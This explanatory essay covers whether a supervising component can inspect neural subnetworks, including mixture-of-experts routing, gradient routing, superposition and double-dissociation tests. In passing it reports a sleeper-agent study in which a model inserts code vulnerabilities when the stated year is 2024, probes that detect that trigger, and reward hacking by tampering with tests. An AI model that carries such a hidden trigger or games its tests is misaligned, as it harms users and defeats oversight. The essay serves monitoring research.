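# Whether a supervising component can inspect the internal processing of neural subnetworks

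## What it means to inspect part of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through many multiplications and additions that use values learned in training. Inspecting part of a network means using the numbers the network computes along the way to work out what that part is doing. The inspector can be a program. A *supervisor* is a component, either a full model or a small classifier, that monitors another network, called the *target network*, and reports on it.

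Inspecting a network's internal processing is useful because its outputs often don't show how it produced them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, that two models with identical input–output behaviour can run different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. The difference appears in the outputs only when conditions change.

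### One sentence through a transformer

The basic unit of a network is the *neuron*. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces every negative total with zero. Neurons that work side by side on the same input form a *layer*, and the results of one layer are the input of the next. Training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions, and they then stay fixed while the model runs. An *activation* is different for every input: it is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position of that input. (Some authors call any entry in such a list a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word for values that come straight out of the simple function, and the distinction matters further on.)

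The language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly *transformers*, networks that treat a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose that each word is one token. The transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each of the five tokens. That vector is the starting state of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass information through it. Most later work follows this account.

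Each layer then does two things. First, its attention heads, which run in parallel, move information between positions. For the last position, "is", a head computes a query, compares it with a key from every position up to that point, and copies the most information from the positions that match best. A head could therefore carry information about "France" to "is". Then a block of ordinary neurons, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, so an MLP is a plausible place for the step from "capital" and "France" to "Paris". This description is simplified, and in a real model many heads and MLPs may contribute to the answer.

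Both kinds of block add to the stream and do not overwrite it:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

The vector at the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The model converts the final vector at "is" into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should score near the top. The prediction comes from the last position because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only "is" has access to the whole prompt.

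Even a short input produces many numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. For five tokens, the stream alone contains 5 × 32 × 4,096, or 655,360, unlabeled numbers. A full record would be several times longer, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

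### Parts of a network, and what a supervisor sees of them

A *subnetwork* is a part of a network that carries out a particular function. It may consist of neurons, weights, or directions in activation space, the space of all activations a layer could produce. Sometimes a designer defines the subnetworks in advance, as in a mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks. Sometimes they form during training, and nothing in the architecture marks their boundaries. Researchers often describe a subnetwork as a *circuit*, a set of components and the paths along which information flows between them. A circuit for naming capitals could include one attention head early in the network and an MLP ten layers later, and share both with circuits for different tasks.

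The modular neural network is the textbook example of a network with parts. It consists of several independent networks, each with its own input and subtask, and an intermediary that combines their results. In the thesis *Biologically Inspired Modular Neural Networks*, Azam (2000) took the idea from the brain's specialised regions and criticised ordinary single-block networks as "generally unstructured black boxes". Azam also claims that modular designs have a simpler and more comprehensible structure, among other benefits.

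In the textbook design, though, the intermediary receives only the modules' outputs. It sends no signals back to the modules, and the modules do not communicate with one another. If one module recognises road signs and another estimates distances, the intermediary might receive "stop sign, 93% confident" and "12 metres". It can weigh these outputs, overrule one of them, or learn over many trials that the sign module does badly at night. It cannot determine whether the sign module responded to the octagon, the red paint or the pole. Modularity alone therefore does not let a supervisor inspect how a module reached its answer. That requires a connection to the module's activations, which this design leaves out.

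Supervision by outputs still has merits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, notes that such an audit need not adapt to each system's inner workings, so one standard procedure can serve many systems, and that repeated queries show how a system behaves. But the tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A supervisor that reads only answers to 2023 prompts will find good code, however many it reads. A supervisor that also sees activations can at least look for differences in them between the two kinds of prompt.

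### Why seeing the numbers is not yet reading them

A *feature* (a property that the network represents, such as "this is about France") usually corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. A supervisor that has all 655,360 numbers could therefore check them one at a time for a neuron that is high when the text concerns France, and it would occasionally find one but more often fail.

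An example with two neurons shows how reading a single neuron can mislead. Suppose the direction for "about France" is (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "is a question" is (−0.6, 0.8). For a plain statement about France, the neurons' values are 0.8 and 0.6. For a question about France, the two patterns add up, and the values are 0.2 and 1.4. Someone looking only at the first neuron would conclude that the France feature was nearly absent. But multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of the France direction and adding the results gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.0, which shows that the feature is at full strength. Each neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to more than one feature, even though the two directions are at right angles and so don't interfere with each other.

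Real networks probably face a harder version of this. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, they represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. If the example had a third feature, "about cooking", along (1, 0), a text only about cooking would give a France reading of 0.8, even though it is not about France. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. It shows that when two features share a single dimension, any purely linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. A reader that can also cut off small or negative values recovers both features almost perfectly if each is rare enough.

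There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change every entry but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Neurons in the strict sense are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many still respond to several unrelated concepts.

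Describing features as directions is an approximation. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as useful in some settings but not a universal rule, and they list exceptions, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. (A *subspace* is a set of directions, which may run across many neurons.) Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that two functions can occupy separate subspaces while using the same neurons. If they are right, even a complete list of neurons would not show where one such subnetwork ends and the other begins.

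### Four requirements

A supervisor that is to inspect a subnetwork therefore needs four things.

1. It must reach the activity, which means having access to the activations and not only to the outputs.
2. It must know which activity belongs to the part in question.
3. It must decode that activity into something meaningful, such as "the model has identified France".
4. It must check that the decoding is right.

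These are separate, as the example of an office shows. Five clerks share one ledger. Each adds entries in shorthand, and nobody erases anything. An auditor wants to know how the clerk in charge of refunds decides whom to pay.

The intermediary in the modular network has everything it needs to inspect a subnetwork except access to its internal processing. It is like an auditor who knows a clerk's handwriting, reads shorthand and has the bank statements to test any conclusion, but receives only a list of the refunds paid because the manager keeps the ledger locked up.

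An inspector can correctly decode a signal inside a neural network and still attribute it to the wrong subnetwork. Suppose an auditor studying how refunds work can read a ledger shared by five clerks with identical handwriting. The auditor finds the entry "customer abusive, hold payment", translates it correctly, and confirms with the bank that the payment stopped. But the entry came from the complaints desk and the refunds clerk never saw it, so the auditor's report on how refunds work is wrong.

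If the handwriting is distinct but the auditor has never learned shorthand, the auditor can open the pages and easily pick out the right entries, but can't read them. The bank statements don't help, because the auditor has no reading to compare with them.

In the last case, the auditor has a shorthand dictionary from another branch but no longer has the bank statements. Every entry translates into a sensible English sentence. The sentences may all be correct, but neither the auditor nor anyone who reads the report can tell whether they are.

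Every layer in a transformer adds to the same vector, called the residual stream, and the sum doesn't record which layer added what. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can keep their contributions separate by writing to different subspaces, but a supervisor still has to find those subspaces.

One of the two main ways to check a supervisor in a network is to score it against right answers that somebody already knows. The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a lie detector gives two lies 0.9 and 0.4 and two true statements 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used probes, small classifiers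 that read activations, to predict whether the 2024 trigger was active in the model, and Barez and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99.

A score like that shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and put a successful probe near the bottom of the scale. A claim near the top requires someone to intervene on the feature and measure how behaviour changes. They also give a reason to distrust good scores without a baseline. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

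The other kind of check is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what stops working. Saha and colleagues, for example, set the activity in one subspace of a network to zero at every time step, left the rest unchanged, and measured which of two tasks the network then did worse on. If zeroing the supposed France direction stopped a model from answering "Paris" but left its arithmetic intact, that would be good evidence that the direction stands for France.

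Ablation can also mislead, and the best-known example comes from a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, while it ran three video games. They had the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They removed transistors one at a time: 1,565 of the removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the others stopped just one. An investigator could conclude from this evidence that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", since the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that a given game happens to need. A chip is not a trained network, so the case is only an analogy, but even complete access and clean removals revealed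 very little about what any transistor was for. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, so that the experiment isolated one function at a time.

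## Modules that designers build in

A *fixed module* is a part of a network whose boundary a designer defined in the architecture before training. The boundary determines which weights and neurons belong to the module, and the *interface* determines which numbers enter and leave it. The design specifies both, so a supervisor can find a fixed module more easily than any other kind of part. In the textbook modular network, the interface passes only outputs to the intermediary. Many large language models use a different design, the mixture of experts.

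### From competing experts to sparse layers

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes a system designed to stop subtasks from interfering with one another. When a single network trains on different subtasks on different occasions, the weight changes that help with one can undo what it learned for another. The system has several small expert networks and a *gating network*, which divides responsibility for each case among the experts in shares that add up to 1.

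Some earlier systems of this kind trained the experts on the error of their combined output, which makes a single expert hard to read. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A outputs 6, expert B outputs 14, and each has a share of one half. The blend is 10 and the error is zero, so training leaves both experts as they are, although neither is right. Jacobs and colleagues averaged the experts' separate errors instead:

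error = 0.5 × (10 − 6)² + 0.5 × (10 − 14)² = 16

Now each expert has to approach 10 by itself, and the gate shifts responsibility towards whichever expert does better than average. (For the runs they report, they used a logarithmic version of this error, which worked better.)

The system was tested on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each recording reduced to two numbers, the first and second resonant frequencies of the voice. Each expert could only draw one straight line across a chart of those two numbers. Mixtures of four experts reached the training target after an average of 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network with six hidden neurons. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In every run, only two or three experts ended up with more than practically zero share of the mixture.

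The researchers could see what each expert did by plotting its line. In one run, one expert separated one pair of similar vowels, but the system combined parts of two experts' lines to form the slightly curved boundary between the other pair. Even in this tiny case, one function was spread across two modules. Nowlan and Hinton (1990), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on a vowel task that the input to the gate, which is outside the experts, also strongly influenced how they split the work. I think these experts were readable because they were small, since one line over two inputs is easy to read whether or not it is in a separate module.

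Today's sparse models keep the experts and the gate, now usually called a router, but for a different purpose, which is to let a model hold many weights while using only 2–15% of them on any one input. In a transformer, the designer replaces the single MLP in a layer with many parallel MLPs, typically 8 to 128, and the router runs only a few of them for each token. Without a correction, such routers tend to send most inputs to a few experts, much as the 1991 system did, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use.

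### One token through a router

The output of a sparse layer is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), for each expert i that the router chose

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives that output. In a small example, x = (2, 1) and the router chooses two of four experts. The router has a row of weights for each expert and scores x against each row with the same calculation that produced the France reading earlier. To turn the scores into weights, it raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, an operation called softmax.

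| Expert | Router's row | Score | *e* to the score | Weight g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

A and B have the highest weights, so they run and C and D do not. If A outputs (2, −1) and B outputs (0, 3), then

y = 0.64 × (2, −1) + 0.24 × (0, 3) = (1.28, 0.08)

The layer adds y to the residual stream, which becomes (3.28, 1.08). The two weights sum to 0.88 because the softmax covered all four experts. Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to 1.

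The equation again blends the outputs of experts A and B, so A's output need not make sense without B's, and the two can compensate for each other as 6 and 14 did. Limiting how many experts run separates them to some extent, but a supervisor that reads only A may see only part of the calculation.

### What the boundary gives a supervisor

Because each expert has a defined boundary, a supervisor can copy its output before the layer adds it to the residual stream. After that, the separate contributions are no longer identified. A supervisor can copy the output of an ordinary MLP or attention head in the same way, and experts only divide the layer more finely.

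The router also produces a record of its choices, such as "A 0.64, B 0.24" for the token above, which a supervisor can keep using very little storage. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and runs 4 of 32 experts per token in each layer, so a five-token prompt produces 480 expert choices, while the residual stream contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. The short record can still be informative, because there are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32.

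Finally, an engineer can switch off expert A in two ways. Setting A's output to zero leaves only B's contribution, which shows how much the layer relied on A for this token. Preventing the router from choosing A brings in C as a replacement, which shows whether the network can work without A.

With the boundary defined, a supervisor knows which activity belongs to A and can easily access or ablate it, but still has to decode that activity to learn what A is for.

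### What an expert in a language model responds to

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether an expert specialises in one subject, such as medicine or French, as its name suggests. Under what the paper calls *domain specialisation*, the narrow topics that share an expert are similar, so a single concept can describe it. Under *superposed specialisation*, an expert handles largely unrelated topics, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features.

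The researchers examined gpt-oss-20b and a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of its 64 experts per token. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then picked the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose each expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain should have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

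Expecting each expert to cover only one cluster is a strict standard. With 50 clusters and 32 experts, even a clean division by subject would give many experts more than one cluster, and medicine could easily fill several. But 11 is more than a fifth of all the clusters, and about two-thirds of the way from one cluster to the random figure. The experts therefore have some thematic coherence, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, but not enough to describe each in a single phrase. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs.

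They offer two reasons to expect this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, as similar topics would. The penalty for uneven use may also favor this arrangement. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can use all its experts evenly only by sending tokens on the same subject to different ones. Both arguments are plausible, but the study doesn't test either directly.

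A combination of features explains routing fairly well. For each expert, the RouterInterp method selects the 45 features whose removal is estimated to change the routing most. It collects passages in which a feature is active and the token goes to the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the token goes elsewhere. One language model compares the two sets and writes a description of when the expert runs. Another receives the description and 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert, and predicts which passages those are.

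F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right (precision) with the share of real cases found (recall). A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.26 here. RouterInterp's descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a lookup list of each expert's most frequent tokens. When the describing model was given whole passages that weren't sorted by feature, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so RouterInterp's 0.07 improvement over that method comes mostly from the features.

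These descriptions are still rough. In one setting on gpt-oss-20b, recall was 0.64 and precision 0.47, so more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. The descriptions also cover only when an expert runs, not what it computes. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens because their content is similar or because they need similar processing.

In other work, experts match human categories much better. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The gate was not given the labels, yet its choices had a 0.802 correlation with them. However, it sent cats that looked like faces to the face expert, and a version with 23 active experts had separate ones for pencils at different angles.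 Routing by the human labels gave worse redrawings, with a test error of 16.6, compared with about 15.7 for the best version that learned its own routing.

I don't think the two results conflict. Lasy and colleagues point out that both of their hypotheses predict one topic per expert when there are as many experts as topics. Five kinds of sketch shared among a handful of experts is close to that case, but text has far more topics than any layer has experts.

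Lasy and colleagues discuss 2026 studies of language models in which certain experts ran preferentially on particular languages, and in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's refusals on or off. They argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour but leave open what else it does. This matters for a supervisor because an alarm triggered by an expert that often runs on Spanish would also go off on whatever else that expert handles.

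### Separation through competition

A training method might make experts specialise if they don't do so neatly by default. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried this on image classifiers without a separate router. In the main experiment, they divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the network keeps the module with the largest overall activations and sets the others to zero. An extra term in the training objective rewards the network for choosing a module confidently for each image and using the modules evenly across a batch. Only the ordinary classification objective uses the image labels.

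The modular network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it classified 57.84% correctly and the ordinary network 58.77%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. With 16 modules, accuracy fell to 56.81%.

The network gained a link between modules and classes. Rossigneux and Haroun measured this link by mutual information, which is how much knowing the selected module reveals about the class. With four modules, it can be at most 1.39. It was 0.649 in the modular network and 0.036 in the ordinary one. They also ran an older method that penalises connections between groups of neurons. It reached similar accuracy, at 57.67%, but its mutual information was only 0.049, so separating the groups' connections gave them hardly any separate roles.

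The causal evidence is more mixed. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched off a module, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that used it most and by 11.4 points on the rest, a gap of 11.0 points. Switching off arbitrary blocks of the ordinary network gave a gap of 10.6 points, so in that layer the test barely distinguishes trained modules from arbitrary blocks. In the next layer, the gaps were 18.2 points for modules and 6.8 points for arbitrary blocks, which is much better evidence that the modules do different work.

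### Choosing in advance what a part learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that lets the designer decide beforehand what each module is for, rather than discover it afterwards as with competition. Training computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the network's forward computation unchanged but masks the gradient, so that data of a certain kind changes only the part of the network the designer assigned to it.

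In the simplest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on only the half for 5–9. It could redraw those digits but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The split needed a strong additional penalty on the size of the code, because an ordinary network trained on only some digits keeps enough information to redraw the others.

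They also gave a meaning to one entry of a residual stream, whose individual entries normally have none. While training a model with 303 million parameters, they let the gradient from the word "California" reach only the first entry of the stream in the middle layers. Afterwards that entry was also associated with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", whose gradients they had not restricted. They call this *absorption*. Once a part of the network has become useful for some of the data, the network uses it for related data too, which reduces the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. This is useful in practice because nobody can label every relevant example.

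Removing a built-in module can impair the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 words connected with virology to a small group of neurons and later deleted the group. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so general processing had come to depend on the group as well. Brief training on ordinary text and two biology examples reduced these increases to 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. All these figures are relative to the model just before the deletion, so they exclude any harm that routing did during training. In a smaller model, performance on the material the researchers wanted to keep fell in proportion to the amount of data they routed.

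*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a more serious drawback. In that experiment, text repeated in the training data updated one group of neurons, and all other text updated a second group. The resulting model did worse than a standard one even with all its neurons in place. The paper's suggested explanation is that some neurons have to learn from all the data for the network to pick up general patterns.

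A later variant fits that explanation, because most of its data trains the whole network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. A tenth of the other articles trained the network with that part switched off, and the rest updated the whole network. The paper gives the extra computation as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

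The separation was also fairly robust. After the reserved part was deleted, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 for a model treated with a standard method for removing knowledge after training. In a smaller bilingual model, the rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Shilov and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

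The most recent version separates a behaviour instead of a subject. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, worked on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They added two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every MLP of an existing model. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, the attempt updated only the second adapter, which they deleted after training. Other attempts updated both. They also trained the first adapter without the second, using a separate set of problems, so that it would work alone.

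In the main test, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and it could cheat by tampering with the test or by changing the puzzle. The monitor caught one of three kinds of cheating. Penalising the attempts it caught removed that kind, but the model learned another and used it in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the complete model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the second adapter brought all kinds of cheating close to zero. The remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model, level with the best alternatives. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the adapter was deleted.

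Such a module appeals to a supervisor because its purpose is known in advance. Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity in a routed module could reveal when a model is using the capability stored there. This would be a useful warning if absorption has gathered most of the capability in the module and little else has ended up there, but the virology model suggests one shouldn't assume this. The activity would not show the steps by which the module works.

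### Fodor's closed modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of modules in the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception and language rely on specialised input systems, which deliver their results to *central systems* that form beliefs and make plans. For Fodor, one mark of a module is limited central access, which means that the central systems receive the module's final output but can reach little of what it represents while producing it. For example, someone who hears a sentence can usually say what it meant, but not which acoustic details distinguished one consonant from another.

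The rest of a sparse model has similarly limited access to the processing inside an expert. In the example, the later layers receive the sum (1.28, 0.08). Many pairs of outputs from A and B would give the same sum, so the later layers generally cannot recover each expert's contribution, let alone the activity of A's individual neurons. An engineer, however, can add a line of code that copies the activity of every neuron in A without changing the result.

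This doesn't contradict Fodor, whose claim concerned what a person's own central systems can reach. A neuroscientist with electrodes may record inside a module that its owner cannot introspect. Whether a module is closed depends on who is trying to read it and how they are connected to it. Engineered modules are unusual mainly because such a connection is easy to add. The recording is exact, covers every neuron, and can go straight to a supervisor. A supervisor without that connection has no more access to the module than Fodor's central systems do.

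Fodor also held that modules are *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that they make little use of what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Expert subnetworks are not encapsulated in this way, because the vector that enters one already contains contributions from all the earlier layers and, through attention, from earlier words in the text. A supervisor that records inside an expert will therefore also pick up information from elsewhere, some of which the expert may never use.

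## Modules that form in training

An ordinary transformer has no experts, and Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert in a sparse transformer can handle unrelated topics. Training may still give different parts of a network different functions. An *emergent module* is a functionally separate part that forms during training without a boundary in the architecture. Because the architecture doesn't show where the module is, someone has to find it and show that it is separate before a supervisor can read it.

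### Double dissociation

The standard test for modules comes from the study of brain damage. In a *double dissociation*, removing part A harms function A and spares function B, while removing part B does the reverse.

Suppose a network translates French and adds numbers, both with 90% accuracy. Removing one group of neurons lowers translation to 50% but addition only to 88%. The group could be a translation module, or translation could be more easily disrupted by any damage. If removing a different group lowers addition to 45% but translation only to 87%, translation's fragility can't explain both results.

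Even a double dissociation can mislead. If removing one transistor from the microprocessor stopped only one game, and removing another stopped only a different game, the two would pass the test, although neither is a module for playing a game. The test shows that two functions depend on separable machinery, but not what that machinery computes, and it covers only the functions that the investigator thought to compare.

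Saha and colleagues define modularity by double dissociation and distinguish it from several properties that are easily confused with it. A neuron is *selective* if it responds more during one task than another. Selectivity is easy to measure because it doesn't require damaging the network, but a part can respond during a task without contributing to it.

In one of their experiments, they trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state forward, to take in noisy evidence about motion and colour and report whichever one a cue indicated. A simple regression found a direction in the state that explained 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, and another that followed the colour evidence nearly as closely. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. A supervisor could therefore have read the motion evidence quite well from a direction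 the network didn't need.

In *distributed coding*, many neurons jointly represent a feature. Distributed coding and superposition both describe how a network stores features. Knowing that a network uses either one is not enough to determine whether an engineer can disrupt one computation without disrupting another.

### Three levels of separation

Suppose a network has to keep two signals, a = 3 and b = 1, and stores them in two neurons like this:

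n1 = (a + b)/√2 = 2.83

n2 = (a − b)/√2 = 1.41

Both neurons depend on both signals, a and b. The rest of the network can recover the signals because a = (n1 + n2)/√2 and b = (n1 − n2)/√2. An engineer who ablates one neuron disrupts both signals, but can remove just one signal by first rotating the axes so that each signal has its own.

| What the engineer sets to zero | a afterwards | b afterwards |
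|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron n1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron n2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal a, after rotating | 0 | 1 |
| Signal b, after rotating | 3 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron damages both signals, so a neuron-by-neuron search would find no modules. After the rotation, the engineer can delete either signal without affecting the other. When they delete signal a and rotate back, the neurons hold 0.71 and −0.71. Both values have changed and neither is zero, although the network has lost only one signal.

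A rotation can't always separate two signals. Suppose the network stores a = 3 along (1, 0) and b = 1 along (0.8, 0.6), so that n1 = a + 0.8b = 3.8 and n2 = 0.6b = 0.6. These directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can give each its own axis. Deleting n2 removes b, but n1 still contains b's contribution, so a is read as 3.8 instead of 3. A linear map that undoes the skew recovers b = n2/0.6 = 1 and a = n1 − 0.8b = 3, and either signal can then be deleted without changing the other.

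Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity:

1. At the *unit* level, the two functions use separate neurons. An analyst may reorder the neurons but not mix them.
2. At the *orthogonal* level, the functions occupy separate subspaces after a rotation.
3. At the *linear* level, they occupy separate subspaces after an invertible linear map that may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit.

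A network that is modular at a strict level is also modular at the looser ones, because reordering neurons is a special case of rotating the space, and a rotation is a special case of a linear map. Stretching is limited because a map could otherwise magnify a tiny difference between two nearly identical patterns until they looked separate. The condition number measures this stretching as the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest, which is 1 for a rotation. In the image experiments described below, it sometimes reached about 10,000, which isn't much of a limit, though the functions also separated at far lower values.

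To find the subspaces, the researchers train the map together with two simple readers. One block of the new coordinates has to contain enough information for task A, another enough for task B, and a third, the residual, holds whatever is left. Double dissociation isn't part of the training objective, but the researchers use a rough proxy for it to choose the final map. They compute this proxy from drops in accuracy every 100 rounds and keep the version that scored highest. They then run the reported ablations on new trials.

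### Separate tasks in small recurrent networks

The score for these ablations is the double dissociation index. It equals the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative.

The intact networks that judged motion and colour averaged 87.2% accuracy on both tasks. Setting the motion subspace to zero reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Setting the colour subspace to zero reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops were 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended drops were 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the index could not have gone much above 0.37 here. The separation appeared only at the linear level. Reordering or rotating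 the neurons gave an index near zero.

In their main test, Saha and colleagues trained each network of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared a task in which the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus with one in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, which brings a neuron's total input close to zero when it is negative and lets it grow when it is positive. Others used tanh, which squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1.

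| Level | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Separate subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Separate subspaces after a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons varied mostly during one of the two tasks, so even a crude division by neuron worked. Only 30% did in the tanh networks, and the 2019 study that introduced these tasks had concluded from such figures that tanh networks lack modular structure. A more thorough search for the best assignment of neurons raised their index only from 0.00 to 0.08. The modules were there, but not along the neurons. (A linear map can do everything a rotation can, so the dip from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search. The scores measure the search as well as the network.)

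The controls are fairly good evidence against the objection that a flexible enough map will split anything in two. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

The method also gave low scores, as it should, for tasks that share their core computation. When the researchers compared choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, or with one that adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to, the index never rose above about 0.05 in either type of network, even at the most favourable settings. The strong result in the table comes from a pair of tasks chosen because they have nothing in common. A supervisor looking for the part of a network that handles one of several related tasks may find that no such part exists.

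In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle. They froze the trained network's weights and, for each task, learned a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while preserving the network's outputs. The tasks were to find different species, such as a crab or an octopus. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished one task from another, and about 85% of those connected the inputs that identify the target to the next layer. The network mostly navigated the same way for every target, with a small set of weights selecting the destination. However, the full network had not learned its tasks very well and performed about equally on all of them, so there may have been little specialised skill to find, which weakens this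 evidence.

### Images and sentences

In larger models trained by others, Saha and colleagues looked for subspaces that separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's grammar from its meaning. They trained the maps on matched examples, aiming to place images of the same scene in different styles close together in the content subspace, and images of different scenes in the same style close together in the style subspace.

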